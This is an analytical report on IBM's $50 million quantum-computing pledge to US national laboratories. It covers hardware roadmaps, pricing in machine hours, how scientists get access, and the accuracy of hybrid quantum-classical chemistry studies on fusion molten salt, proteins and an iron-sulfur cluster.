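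IBM's method, probabilistic error amplification, refines the extrapolation described earlier. The user first measures which errors the gates tend to make, then inserts extra errors of the same kinds at random instead of repeating gates. This can need fewer shots than the formula gives, but if the extrapolated curve has the wrong shape, the answer will be wrong however many shots the user collects. A related method, probabilistic error cancellation, avoids this bias if the user has measured the noise accurately. It needs more shots, roughly e<sup>4pG</sup> times as many as a perfect machine would need when every gate matters.

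IBM announced the 7,500-gate result without specifying the circuit, the quantity its researchers estimated or the number of shots they took. Laboratories should therefore treat 7,500 gates as a size that has worked for a favourable problem. For a circuit in which every gate affects the answer, the practical limit is probably closer to 2,000 gates at today's error rates.

### IBM's plans up to 2031

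IBM expects Nighthawk to improve steadily for the next two years. *The future of computing is quantum-centric* (2026) sets out IBM's plan for 7,500 gates in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 15,000 in 2028. IBM reached 7,500 on schedule, though on a single 120-qubit chip, where the plan had allowed for up to three linked chips with 360 qubits.

On 11 November 2026 IBM announced the next version, Nighthawk r3, which it is designing to run 10,000 gates on 520 qubits. The number of qubits will more than quadruple while the number of gates grows by only a third, so circuits that use the whole chip will have to be shallower. IBM puts the total of physical qubits, including couplers and reset components, at 2,034. If r3 has one reset component per qubit, as r2 does, 994 of these are couplers. One time step of the magnet simulation would then take 994 gates, so r3 could run about ten steps, compared with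 34 on r2 today. A user who needed only 120 of the qubits could run about 46 steps.

In 2027 IBM plans to link two r3 chips into one system of 1,040 qubits. In April 2025 it had planned to reach a similar size with nine 120-qubit chips, according to IBM (2025). Larger chips make sense because the links between chips are still relatively poor. In tests this year, IBM transferred a qubit's state from one chip to another with 99.3% fidelity, against a target of 99.9%. The 0.7% error is more than twice the average for a gate within the chip.

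Error mitigation will still have an exponential overhead when Nighthawk can run more gates, so IBM is developing a separate line of processors with error correction, leading to the fault-tolerant Starling, planned for 2029. IBM (2025) set out the steps. Loon, a test chip from 2025, has the longer connections that IBM's error-correcting code needs. Kookaburra, due in 2026, is meant to store and process error-corrected information in one module, and Cockatoo is meant to link two such modules in 2027.

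Starling is meant to have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million gates. In June, IBM (2026) said this was 20,000 times as many operations as today's systems can run, which is correct if today's limit is 5,000. Against the newer figure of 7,500, it is about 13,000 times as many. To do this without error mitigation, Starling would need a logical error rate of around 1 in 100 million. A full-length circuit would then run without error about 37% of the time, the same as for 1,000 gates in the table above.

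The comparison is only approximate, because IBM expects to count a different operation on fault-tolerant machines. On those machines, many two-qubit gates take relatively few resources, while an operation called the T gate takes more because it is hard to protect from errors. A circuit with few T gates is also easy to simulate on an ordinary computer. A T gate acts on a single qubit, so a count of T gates cannot simply replace today's QuOps.

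IBM has demonstrated experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). DOE wants 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations, about 230 times as many, by late 2028. That deadline is a year before Starling is due, but DOE wants only half as many qubits as Starling is meant to have, so an intermediate machine might meet the target.

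The engineering is also incomplete. Starling will need about 12 connected cooling modules, according to Oliver Dial, IBM's vice-president for quantum systems, in El Español's *IBM avanza en su ordenador cuántico tolerante a fallos* (2026). By August IBM had connected two. Some outside experts are checking the plan. In October IBM entered the third stage of an evaluation of designs for fault-tolerant machines by DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to IBM's *Research and innovation press releases* (2026). IBM has met several of its hardware targets, but its 2029 target is for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

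### Does the pledge include the later machines?

The pledge names only Heron and Nighthawk, but it seems inevitable that IBM will replace some processors over the five years. IBM retires older processor families as it adds new ones, and the first Heron dates from December 2023, so the laboratories are unlikely to be using Heron in 2031. IBM has already been flexible about versions, since the speed it quoted in July was for a Nighthawk that came out in September.

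The pledge will probably cover Nighthawk r3, because IBM named the Nighthawk family, although the pledge describes Nighthawk as a 120-qubit processor. Starling is much less certain to be included. IBM has said that clients will be able to use it, but time on the first such machine will be scarce, and IBM could value an hour on it far more highly than an hour on Nighthawk, which would use up the $50 million sooner. Even if IBM includes Starling and delivers it on time, the laboratories would have it for at most the last two and a half years of the pledge. Until then, they will use noisy machines, on which long circuits need extra shots.

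## How much computing does $50 million buy, and who can use it?

At IBM's public prices, $50 million buys about 8,700 to 17,400 hours of quantum computing, or one machine running day and night for one to two years. That is a small share of IBM's capacity, but a lot compared with the laboratories' existing programmes, in which a project typically gets an hour or two a month. Neither IBM nor the Department of Energy (DOE) appears to have announced how scientists can apply for the pledged time.

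### From dollars to hours

IBM sells quantum time by the minute and charges less per minute to customers who commit to buying more. The first three columns below come from IBM's current price list, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Plan | Starting price per minute | Minimum purchase | Hours for $50 million | Share of one machine's time over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-As-You-Go | $96 | 1 second | 8,700 | 20% |
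| Flex | $72 | 400 minutes | 11,600 | 26% |
| Premium | $48 | 5,200 minutes a year | 17,400 | 40% |

The estimates below use the Premium price of $48 a minute unless otherwise stated. This price is probably the best guide to how much computing the pledge would buy, because the pledge averages $10 million a year and the smallest Premium subscription costs only about $250,000 a year. One of the laboratories' existing programmes also uses the Premium plan. At $96 a minute, the pledge would buy half as much.

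Even $48 a minute is only a starting price. Extra services could raise it, and a customer spending $10 million a year could probably negotiate a discount. At $30 a minute, for example, the pledge would cover about 27,800 hours.

In July, IBM Research reported 15 working machines with an average uptime above 97%. At that uptime, 15 machines would provide about 640,000 hours over five years, so the pledge would use 1.4% to 2.7% of that time. The true share will differ because IBM keeps adding and retiring machines.

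In November 2026, IBM began counting usage in "resource units" instead of minutes. One unit covers one minute on a quantum processor, so the price has not changed. However, according to IBM's *Plans overview*, customers can also use units for classical computing and ready-made software. If IBM measures the pledge in these units, part of the $50 million could go to classical computing, which the laboratories already have plenty of.

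### What IBM charges for

IBM charges for the whole time a job occupies the processor, including preparation and waiting. For a job without advanced error mitigation, IBM's *Workload usage* gives this rule of thumb:

seconds charged = 2 + 0.00035 × number of shots

The 2 seconds cover preparation, such as loading the circuits into the control electronics. Each shot then takes about 350 microseconds, including a 250-microsecond wait between shots. That time fits Heron well, but Nighthawk r2 has a much shorter wait, and a shot of a long circuit takes about 50 microseconds on it.

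If preparation also takes 2 seconds on Nighthawk r2, a job of 10,000 shots would take 5.5 seconds on Heron and 2.5 on Nighthawk, making Nighthawk only about twice as fast. A job of a million shots would take 352 seconds on Heron and 52 on Nighthawk, making Nighthawk almost seven times as fast. Laboratories can therefore save a lot of time by combining many circuits into one large job.

Some methods need a classical computer to analyse each result before the next circuit can run. A user can reserve the quantum computer for this, but IBM then charges for the whole session, including time when the machine is idle. Suppose each round takes 10 seconds of quantum computing and 50 seconds of analysis. Sixty rounds would use ten minutes of quantum computing, worth $480, but IBM would charge for the full hour, or $2,880. Users also pay for time lost through their own mistakes, but not for jobs that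 fail because of a fault in IBM's system.

In practice, users get far fewer shots per minute than the formula allows. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Berkeley tells applicants to expect about 30,000 shots a minute on chips with Heron's layout, less than a fifth of what the formula gives for a large job. NERSC estimates that chips with a grid layout are ten times slower, but it published that estimate before Nighthawk r2 came out. The grid chips available then were early Nighthawks, which wait 4 milliseconds between shots, according to IBM's *Latest updates*.

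At NERSC's rates, the pledge would buy about 31 billion shots on Heron or 3 billion on an early Nighthawk. It would buy more than 200 billion on Nighthawk r2 if that processor also ran at about a fifth of its top speed for long circuits. IBM lists one price per plan, whichever processor the customer uses. The choice of machine could therefore change the amount of computing more than sixtyfold, while IBM's highest listed price is only double its lowest.

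### What the hours could achieve

The table below adds prices to the earlier estimates for Nighthawk r2, which were based on one error per 1,000 two-qubit gates and a final uncertainty of about 0.03.

| Two-qubit gates | Time charged | Cost of one result | Results for $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 seconds | $2 | 26 million |
| 5,000 | 18 minutes | $880 | 57,000 |
| 7,500 | 46 hours | $130,000 | 380 |
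| 10,000 | 9 months | $20 million | 2 |

These estimates overstate the cost of problems in which many of the errors don't affect the answer. Even so, the pledge could pay for a huge number of short calculations or a handful of very long ones.

Quantum Credits, IBM's programme of free access for researchers, gives another measure of the pledge's size. By 2025, IBM had granted more than 30,000 hours through it, and a typical project used five to ten. At that rate, the pledge could support between 1,700 and 3,500 projects. The programme had contributed to more than 160 peer-reviewed papers, or about one for every 190 hours, so the pledge would lead to roughly 90. This is a very crude estimate, partly because the machines have become much faster. A 2023 experiment that IBM considers a landmark now takes 80 minutes, which would cost about $3,800.

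At $48 a minute, those 30,000 hours would be worth $86 million. IBM had therefore already given researchers more machine time than it is now promising the laboratories, although many of those hours were on slower machines.

### What the gift costs IBM

The pledged time will probably cost IBM much less than its list price. IBM has to cool its machines and pay the people who maintain them whether or not anyone submits a job, so an extra hour on an idle machine costs it little beyond any help it gives the user. On a busy machine, a laboratory's job may delay a paying customer's, and any business IBM loses as a result is part of the cost of the gift.

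There is little public evidence about how much spare capacity IBM has. When IBM introduced the Flex plan in 2025, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *IBM launches Flex Plan for quantum computing, aims to expand use cases* saw it as a sign that IBM had capacity to offer, unlike most of its competitors. But in October the only listed Nighthawk r2 had a long queue, which suggests that time on the newest machine is scarce, although IBM added a second one, ibm_chicago, in November. Hours on Heron therefore probably cost IBM less than hours on Nighthawk r2, even though their list price is the same.

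Accountants normally value a donated service at the price it would fetch in an ordinary sale. For a customer this large, that would probably be a negotiated price below IBM's list price. A laboratory that would not have paid $48 a minute may think the time is worth less than that, or it may have lacked the budget.

The gift would cost IBM more if it replaced time that DOE already buys, because IBM would lose that income. DOE's Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility has bought subscriptions to the services of IBM and other quantum companies, according to the facility's *Quantum Computing User Program (QCUP) Access*, which does not give the price.

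OLCF's user programme belongs to a DOE initiative called Quantum User Expansion for Science and Technology (QUEST), which helps researchers use quantum computers from different companies. Congress authorised $34.7 million for QUEST in fiscal 2026 and $36.5 million in fiscal 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §8854*, but it decides separately how much DOE can spend. At list price, IBM's average of $10 million a year would equal more than a quarter of either authorised amount.

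### What if the laboratories use less?

The $50 million is a maximum. To reach it, the laboratories would need to use $10 million of computing a year, or about 208,000 minutes at $48 a minute. Under the limits in OLCF's *IBM Quantum*, a project can normally use 100 minutes in any 28 days, or about 1,300 a year, so it would take 160 projects using their full allowance to reach that total.

*High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLCF's quantum programme supported 88 projects in 2024 on four companies' machines. The programme has grown since, and other laboratories have users too. Even so, the laboratories seem unlikely to use all the pledged time unless they give projects much larger allocations. Projects could use much more time, since a single result from a 7,500-gate circuit could take 46 hours.

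How much computing the laboratories get also depends on whether unused time expires. Customers on the Flex plan must use their minutes within a year of buying them. Suppose IBM offers the laboratories $10 million worth of time each year under a similar rule, and they use 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and so on, reaching 100% in the fifth. They would receive only $30 million worth in total.

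IBM has not said publicly whether scientists can carry over unused time. If they can, they might do better to save some of it, because at a constant price per minute, each dollar buys more computing as the machines get faster. But scientists who wait too long may not have learned to use the machines well by the time better ones arrive.

### How scientists get time now

At Oak Ridge, researchers can apply to OLCF's Quantum Computing User Program at any time. The program accepts people from national laboratories, universities, government and industry. Applicants must explain their scientific method and why it needs a quantum computer. OLCF's Quantum Resource Utilization Council and independent referees then judge the proposal's merit and feasibility. Successful applicants must renew their projects every six months and report every quarter.

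The 100-minute limit applies to a moving window, so a minute used today becomes available again about four weeks later. After the first ten minutes, a project's jobs get slightly lower priority. Researchers can ask the council for more than 100 minutes, and any extra minutes it approves do not lower their jobs' priority.

Users with an allocation can't predict when their jobs will run, because IBM's scheduler shares the machines among OLCF and many other organisations. According to OLCF's *Quantum Computing User Program*, researchers can also apply for quantum and supercomputer time together, and reviewers assess the two requests jointly.

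NERSC has a smaller programme, which NERSC researcher Jan Balewski said at the launch offered "limited but generous access" (Ball, 2025, *NERSC Launches IBM Quantum Innovation Center*). NERSC's 2026 call for proposals offered awards of up to six months, typically with up to 60 minutes of computing time every 28 days. A six-month award at that maximum rate totals about 390 minutes, worth nearly $19,000 at the Premium price.

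Applying takes a good deal of preparation. The project must fit DOE's mission, and applicants must supply the complete circuits they intend to run first and estimate the quantum resources they need. NERSC strongly encourages them to simulate the circuits, or smaller versions, beforehand. An applicant's institution must also sign agreements with both NERSC and IBM. Staff from both organisations help the team, which may be worth as much to a beginner as the machine time.

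Los Alamos National Laboratory joined IBM's quantum network in 2020. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos joins IBM quantum computing network*, this gave its researchers access to 15 machines and was expected to shorten their waits considerably. The laboratory is also bringing up to three dozen quantum researchers together in a new centre, whose work includes national security. The IBM arrangement seems to be mainly for the laboratory's own researchers, whereas the programmes at Oak Ridge and NERSC accept outside applicants.

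### Who will get the pledged time?

The simplest option would be to add the pledged time to the programmes at Oak Ridge and NERSC, which already have reviewers and user agreements. DOE's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requested money to continue giving researchers access to commercial quantum computers through open competitions judged on merit. There is no public sign yet that the pledge will work this way. In August, OLCF's *Quantum Computing User Forum highlights advances in quantum research* (2026) described the annual meeting of Oak Ridge's quantum users as complementing the Genesis Mission, but did not mention the IBM time.

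More time would help these users. By NERSC's conversion, a full six-month award provides about 12 million shots on Heron, roughly half of what a single result from a 5,000-gate circuit may need. Nighthawk r2 could produce the same result in 18 minutes, if the team can get time on it.

DOE could instead run a separate competition for Genesis teams. That would tie the time more closely to the mission, but DOE would need to find enough teams with a suitable problem. Dividing the hours equally among the 17 laboratories would be easier to administer, but each would get only about 200 hours a year, whether or not it had a use for them.

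IBM and the laboratories could also use the time for joint projects. IBM (2025) had already set out plans to work with DOE-funded quantum centres at Oak Ridge, Fermilab, Argonne and Brookhaven. In November 2026, IBM announced plans for a platform with NVIDIA and Fermilab that would place IBM quantum computers beside NVIDIA's AI systems. IBM is also developing a platform with Oak Ridge and AMD that will put AMD processors in the same computing centre as IBM's quantum machines in Poughkeepsie, New York, according to FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD to launch quantum error correction*. Such projects could use a lot of time quickly, and if they took most of it, scientists without an existing link to IBM would be less likely to benefit.

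Security rules may further limit who can take part. OLCF's quantum programme accepts only open, fundamental research and does not allow export-controlled data. Using such data at NERSC requires written approval from both Berkeley Lab and IBM. DOE would probably need a different arrangement to use the pledged time for sensitive national security work.

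## How do quantum computers, supercomputers and AI work together on one problem?

In the chemistry studies IBM presents as models for the Genesis Mission, ordinary computers do most of the computing. They simulate the material and cut the problem into small pieces. The quantum computer then produces candidate arrangements of electrons to include in the calculation, and ordinary computers calculate the energies. So far AI has mainly sped up the simulations, and the AI agents IBM describes do not appear in the published results.

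IBM's main example is *Quantum Computations on Fusion Blanket Molten Salts* (Das, Pinheiro Dos Santos and colleagues, 2026), a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Cleveland Clinic and IBM published at the end of June.

### Why fusion researchers study molten salt

Many planned fusion plants would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium comes from seawater, but tritium is scarce. A one-gigawatt plant would need about half a kilogram a day, and the world has only about 25 kilograms, enough for 50 days. Such a plant would therefore have to make its own tritium by surrounding the hot plasma with a "blanket" that contains lithium. A neutron from the fusion reaction can split a lithium atom into helium and tritium. A leading blanket material is FLiBe, a molten mixture of lithium fluoride and beryllium fluoride.

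The plant must then get the tritium out of the salt. Tritium gas bubbles out by itself, but tritium that binds to fluorine forms a corrosive compound that is hard to remove, according to IBM's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Cleveland Clinic model chemistry of fusion reactor material*. To predict which will happen, chemists need accurate energies. Their usual method, density functional theory (DFT), approximates the behaviour of the electrons to reduce the computation needed. In earlier work on molten sodium chloride, Thomas Beck of Oak Ridge and two colleagues found that DFT had an error of roughly 10% in the free energy, which determines how readily a substance binds. They cut the error to less than 1% by recalculating small clusters of atoms with a better classical method. The new study tests whether a quantum computer could help supply such corrections for FLiBe.

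### What the AI did

IBM's long-term plan is a loop with three stages. AI agents would first propose and screen salts from an Oak Ridge database covering 70 years of research. Separate calculations would give the amount of tritium each salt would breed. Supercomputers would then simulate the most promising salts atom by atom. Finally, a quantum computer would help calculate how tritium binds in them, and the results would guide the agents' next proposals.

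When IBM Research announced the $50 million pledge, it wrote that AI agents had already "proposed and screened" many candidate salts. Das and colleagues don't report this step in their paper. They studied one salt, FLiBe, because it was already a leading candidate. Agents may have screened other salts in unpublished work, but neither of IBM's accounts names a salt that they proposed or rejected. The published study therefore covers parts of the second and third stages of the loop, and the first has not been publicly tested.

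The AI in the paper is a model that predicts the forces between atoms. To follow the atoms in a hot liquid, a computer has to recalculate these forces for every two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) of simulated time. This would take far too long with DFT alone. The researchers trained the model during the simulation. Where its predictions were most uncertain, the software ran a DFT calculation and added the result to the training data. The finished model closely reproduced the measured density of FLiBe over a wide range of temperatures. These simulations ran on two DOE supercomputers, Perlmutter at Berkeley and Frontier at Oak Ridge.

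### From a liquid to 594 small problems

The researchers took nine clusters of 21 atoms each from the simulated liquid. To study how tritium binds, they took nine more clusters of 23 atoms, one of them tritium, and calculated the energy of each of these clusters with and without the tritium.

Even 21 atoms are too many for today's quantum computers, so the researchers divided each cluster into fragments, one for each atom. Each fragment contains the atom's own orbitals and the nearby orbitals that affect it most. An orbital is a state that can hold up to two electrons, one of each spin ("up" and "down"), so it takes two qubits, one for each spin. The largest fragment had 33 orbitals, so it needed 66 qubits.

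The clusters yielded 594 fragments. An ordinary computer can easily find the exact answer for a fragment with fewer than 13 orbitals, so the researchers solved 162 fragments that way. They sent the other 432 to ibm_boston, the Heron machine whose error rates appear in the earlier table.

### Sample-based quantum diagonalization

A configuration is one way of placing the electrons in the orbitals. Because electrons repel one another, a molecule's lowest-energy state, its ground state, is a weighted mixture of many configurations. A fragment with 30 orbitals and 12 electrons has about 350 billion possible configurations, but most have almost no weight. In sample-based quantum diagonalization (SQD), the quantum computer looks for the configurations with significant weight, and a classical computer calculates the energy using only those.

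Classical programs have long made similar selections using rules of thumb. One of the method's developers, quoted in Caltech's *New hybrid quantum-classical computing approach used to study chemical systems*, describes the quantum computer as a more rigorous replacement for these rules, but critics dispute that it selects better. *Machine learning for sample-based quantum diagonalization* (Bonilla Vargas, 2026) dates the idea to 2023, and IBM and the Japanese research institute RIKEN later scaled it up to supercomputers.

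For example, a molecule with four orbitals and two electrons, one spin-up and one spin-down, takes eight qubits to represent. The first four show which orbital the spin-up electron is in, and the last four do the same for the spin-down electron, so 1000 1000 means both are in orbital 1. Measuring eight qubits can give 256 results, but only 4 × 4 = 16 of these have one electron of each spin.

1. **Prepare.** The quantum computer runs a circuit that produces a rough version of the ground state. The settings of the circuit come from a classical calculation.
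2. **Sample.** Each shot gives one string of eight digits. Most shots give 1000 1000 (configuration A) or 0100 0100 (configuration B), but noise corrupts some of them.
3. **Repair.** The string 0100 0000 has lost its down electron. Suppose that, in the current estimate of the ground state, this electron spends 80% of its time in orbital 1 and 20% in orbital 2. The software puts the electron back at random, favouring the orbitals that it usually occupies, so the likeliest result is 0100 1000.
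4. **Solve.** A classical computer sets up a table of energies for the configurations it has collected and finds the mixture with the lowest energy. It then updates the estimate used for repairs, and the software goes through steps 3 and 4 again.

The next table gives invented energies for A, B and a third configuration, C (0010 0010). Each number on the diagonal is the energy of one configuration by itself, and the others show how strongly each pair mixes. To keep the example small, we assume that the other 13 configurations do not mix with these three.

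| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 6 |

With A alone, the energy is 0. With A and B, the possible energies E are the solutions of

E² − 3E − 4 = 0,

which are 4 and −1. The lower one, −1, belongs to a mixture of 80% A and 20% B. Mathematicians call this step diagonalization, hence the name of the method. Adding C lowers the energy to about −1.11, the true value for this molecule.

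The repaired string, 0100 1000, is probably wrong, since the original was more likely B. Such mistakes do little harm because they only add a useless configuration to the table, and the computer gives it a weight of zero. Extra configurations can never push the calculated energy below the true one, so the lower of two SQD results for the same molecule is always more accurate.

Missing configurations matter more. C makes up only 1.6% of the true ground state, so even 100 error-free shots have about a one in five chance of missing it. Leaving it out loses a tenth of the energy reduction that comes from mixing configurations. Real molecules have many configurations that are much rarer than C but still matter in total. Bonilla Vargas compares the search to collecting a full set of coupons, where the last few take by far the longest to find.

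SQD needs to sample an important configuration only once, whereas error mitigation has to extract an average from mostly faulty runs. SQD's repair step can also make some faulty shots usable. But noise still ruins shots, and it ruins more of them as circuits get longer. When Bonilla Vargas simulated a 24-qubit circuit with noise like Heron's, 57% of the shots kept the right number of electrons. The repair step also can't detect errors that leave the electron numbers unchanged.

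### How a job travels

**Mapping.** For each salt fragment, classical computers first calculated a simple approximation in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. They then ran coupled cluster, a more accurate method, and used its results to choose the circuit's settings. Preparing one circuit took 10 to 30 minutes.

Software then compiled the circuit, translating it into operations that Heron can perform and assigning it to particular qubits. It placed the spin-up and spin-down orbitals on two parallel zigzag chains of qubits and joined the chains through four extra qubits, which brought the largest circuit to 70 qubits. It chose the positions on the chip with the lowest total error.

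Das and colleagues show the number of two-qubit gates only in a graph, but similar circuits allow an estimate. For their protein study, *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing* (2026), Merz, Shajan and colleagues used circuits of the same type with 3,566 gates for 34 orbitals and 3,820 for 35. The largest salt circuit, with 33 orbitals, therefore probably had about 3,400. At one error per 1,000 gates, only about 3% of its runs would have had no gate errors.

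**Queueing.** A compiled circuit has to wait for a quantum computer, and the classical parts of the job have to wait for a supercomputer. The wait for the supercomputer can be longer than the calculation itself. One of the protein calculations took 78 hours on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, although the computing took only 2.3 hours.

Until this autumn, the scheduler Slurm had no built-in way to represent a quantum processor, so supercomputing centres had to use add-ons. IBM's *SPANK plugin for QRMI*, for example, lets users name the quantum processors they want in the script that starts their job.

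The link IBM announced in November has two parts. The Quantum Resource Management Interface gives Slurm a common way to communicate with quantum computers from different manufacturers. Slurm's "hierarchical resources" feature lets it manage equipment that many nodes share. This suits quantum processors because a single one can serve a whole supercomputer, whereas a GPU sits inside one node.

The link lets a research group submit the quantum and classical parts of its work together as a normal Slurm job, without a separate login or queue. This will probably help most when the quantum computer is at the laboratory. If the computer is in an IBM data centre and has other customers, Slurm can presumably manage only the laboratory's share, and jobs may still have to wait in IBM's queue.

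**Running.** Das and colleagues took 100,000 shots for fragments with fewer than 20 orbitals, which took about 28 seconds, and a million for larger ones, which took about four and a half minutes. Both rates are about 220,000 shots a minute, seven times what NERSC tells applicants to expect on similar chips, so NERSC's figure may be too cautious for large jobs like these.

The whole study used 26.3 hours of quantum time, which would cost about $76,000 at IBM's Premium price. At that price, IBM's pledge could pay for about 660 studies of this size.

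For each fragment, a classical computer repaired the samples, drew ten batches of 3,000 and solved the energy problem for each batch. It did this up to five times, improving the repairs each time. It then took the most important configurations and added every configuration reachable from them by moving one electron. This made the final problem about ten times as large and brought in configurations that the quantum computer had missed. The accuracy of the final energies therefore depends on the classical processing as well as the quantum samples.

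Processing took by far the most computer time, about 6,900 node-hours on ordinary processors and 660 on GPUs. The long classical calculation starts only after the quantum computer has finished with a fragment, so the quantum computer does not have to sit idle during that calculation. This is a practical advantage of SQD because IBM charges for idle time in a reserved session.

### How accurate were the results?

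The quantum computer's part of the calculation was accurate, but dividing the clusters into fragments caused large errors. The errors below are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and chemists generally aim for an error of about 1 kcal/mol.

To test the quantum part, Das and colleagues solved the fragments of the nine salt clusters exactly on Frontier. The clusters' relative energies from the quantum computer differed from the exact ones by 0.3 kcal/mol on average and 0.7 at most. The absolute energies were 2 to 3 kcal/mol too high, but this error was nearly the same for every cluster and so almost cancelled out. Coupled cluster, the classical method that had supplied the circuit settings, was off by up to 3 kcal/mol when applied to the same fragments.

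This comparison is the basis for IBM's statement that the workflow matched the most demanding classical methods, but it covers only the step of solving the fragments. When the researchers used several classical methods to treat each cluster whole, the relative energies differed from those of the quantum workflow by about 12 kcal/mol on average and by almost 30 kcal/mol for one cluster. The whole-cluster methods agreed closely with one another, as did the fragment methods, so Das and colleagues conclude that dividing the clusters into fragments caused the gap.

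An error of 12 kcal/mol would ruin a prediction about tritium. At 900 kelvin, close to the temperature of a working blanket, it would change the predicted balance between bound and free tritium by a factor of about 800, compared with less than 1.5 for an error of 0.7 kcal/mol.

The gap was even larger for the binding of tritium, about 110 kcal/mol on average. In the first cluster, the quantum workflow gave a binding energy of 175 kcal/mol, while the whole-cluster methods gave 285 to 294. The quantum step was again accurate, with an average error of 0.7 kcal/mol against a nearly exact classical solution of the same fragments.

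The exact solutions take a lot of computing time. The classical reference calculations for all three sets of clusters took almost 30,000 GPU node-hours, while SQD needed far less. The paper also lists a classical method that selects configurations without a quantum computer and took only 24 node-hours for all three sets. The tables of energies do not include this method's results, so the paper does not show whether it was as accurate.

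### What did the study reveal about the salt?

The study revealed little new about the salt. Every method showed that the tritium ion binds strongly, which fits earlier simulations in which the ion stayed close to fluoride. The researchers did not calculate the free energy, which they would need to predict how much tritium ends up bound. To calculate it, they would have to average over many more arrangements of the atoms than the nine they used. Beck's earlier work on sodium chloride used 400. They also did not compare FLiBe with other salts, so the results cannot yet help an engineer choose a blanket.

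The nine salt clusters were also fairly easy cases, in which a single configuration dominates the ground state and standard classical methods work best. The researchers have seen other arrangements in the liquid where several configurations compete, and plan to study these next.

The study was more useful as a test of the workflow, because it showed that better fragments are now the priority. But larger fragments will need much larger circuits, since the number of gates grows with the square of the number of orbitals. A fragment with 66 orbitals, twice the current maximum, would need at least 132 qubits and roughly 13,600 two-qubit gates. That is well beyond the 7,500 gates IBM reports for Nighthawk today, though within IBM's 2028 target. Das and colleagues also suggest using AI to design better fragments and predict which configurations matter. This could reduce the number of samples needed.

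### Two other results, and what "accurate" means in them

IBM has also publicised a 210-fold improvement in accuracy for a protein and a 79-fold improvement for an iron-sulfur cluster. In both cases, accuracy was measured against a classical calculation, not a laboratory experiment. The classical method, the density-matrix renormalization group (DMRG), is one of the most accurate for such problems. The table converts all errors to kcal/mol.

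| | Molten salt | Protein | Iron-sulfur cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits in the largest circuit | 70 | 94 | 72 |
| Two-qubit gates | About 3,400 (estimate) | 5,758 | Up to 4,000 |
| Shots | Up to 1 million per fragment | 3 billion in total | 5 million |
| Reported error | At most 0.7, relative energies of salt clusters | 0.06, largest fragment | 2.7 |
| Compared with | Exact solution of the same fragments | DMRG | DMRG |

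A team from the Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM produced the protein result and became a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Their model consists of the protein trypsin, a small molecule that binds to it and 3,135 water molecules. Water accounts for 9,405 of the 12,635 atoms, or about three quarters, although Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM (2026) described the model as a "12,635-atom protein" when announcing the team's place as a finalist. As in the salt study, the researchers worked on one fragment at a time, so no quantum circuit represented the whole protein.

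They used two Heron processors for 239 hours in total to study the proteins trypsin and lysozyme. That time would cost about $690,000 at the Premium price, or 1.4% of IBM's pledge. For one version of the lysozyme calculation, they automated the whole workflow, which then took 62 hours from start to finish. The GPUs kept working on some fragments while the quantum computers sampled others.

The 210-fold figure compares the largest fragment of trypsin with the largest fragment of a smaller protein in an earlier study. The error was 21 millihartree (about 13 kcal/mol) in the earlier study and 0.1 millihartree in the new one. Some fragments are harder to solve than others, so it is fairer to compare the two methods on the same fragments. Merz and colleagues did this for three trypsin fragments, and the new method reduced the error by a factor of 6 to 15. The improvement came mainly from better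 classical processing of the samples.

Accurate fragments did not guarantee a realistic result for the whole protein. Trypsin is known to bind the small molecule in the model, so the binding energy should be negative. The first calculation gave +36 kcal/mol, which would mean the two do not bind. After correcting for the molecule's electric charge, the researchers got −131 kcal/mol. A correction this large suggests the method is not yet ready to predict how well a drug will bind. Merz and colleagues do not claim a quantum advantage.

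The 79-fold result concerns Fe4S4, a cluster of four iron and four sulfur atoms found in many proteins. Many configurations contribute to its ground state, which makes it a harder test than the salt clusters. In an earlier attempt, IBM and RIKEN used a Heron processor together with all of Fugaku. For the new result, which IBM announced on 16 November, they worked with NVIDIA and prepared a more realistic starting state, so the quantum computer sampled more of the important configurations.

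IBM describes the 79-fold gain as an improvement over "earlier runs of the same experiment". The new energy differs from the DMRG value by 4.3 millihartree (2.7 kcal/mol), so a 79-fold gain implies an earlier error of about 340 millihartree. Merz and colleagues list an error of 250 millihartree for an earlier calculation on the same cluster, which would make the gain 58-fold, so IBM was probably comparing with a different run. The improvement is large either way, but the remaining error is still more than twice what chemists usually aim for.

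## How is an AI agent meant to find uses for quantum algorithms?

IBM's agent is meant to search scientific papers for problems that known quantum algorithms could solve faster than ordinary computers can. It would check each possible match against fixed criteria and explain its reasoning. Human experts would make the final decision. The hardest part will probably be rejecting false matches, because many scientific problems look suitable for a quantum algorithm but very few are.

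### Why start from the algorithm?

IBM plans to start with quantum algorithms and look for problems they could solve, an approach known as algorithm-first search. Researchers often work in the other direction, asking a company or laboratory which calculation it finds hardest and then trying to design a quantum algorithm for it.

The main argument for this approach comes from Google, one of IBM's rivals in quantum computing. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025) argues that starting from the problem rarely works, because large quantum speedups need exceptional mathematical structure. Factoring a large number has such structure because it can be turned into finding how often a sequence repeats, which quantum computers do very well. Scheduling an airline's crews may be just as hard, but difficulty alone doesn't make a large quantum speedup possible.

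Babbush and colleagues describe five stages between an idea and a working application. Researchers first discover an algorithm in the abstract, then find specific cases in which it should beat classical computers. In the third stage, they connect it to a real-world use. They then work out exactly what machine it needs, and finally put it into service. IBM's project belongs to the third stage, where researchers have had little success outside code-breaking and simulating quantum systems.

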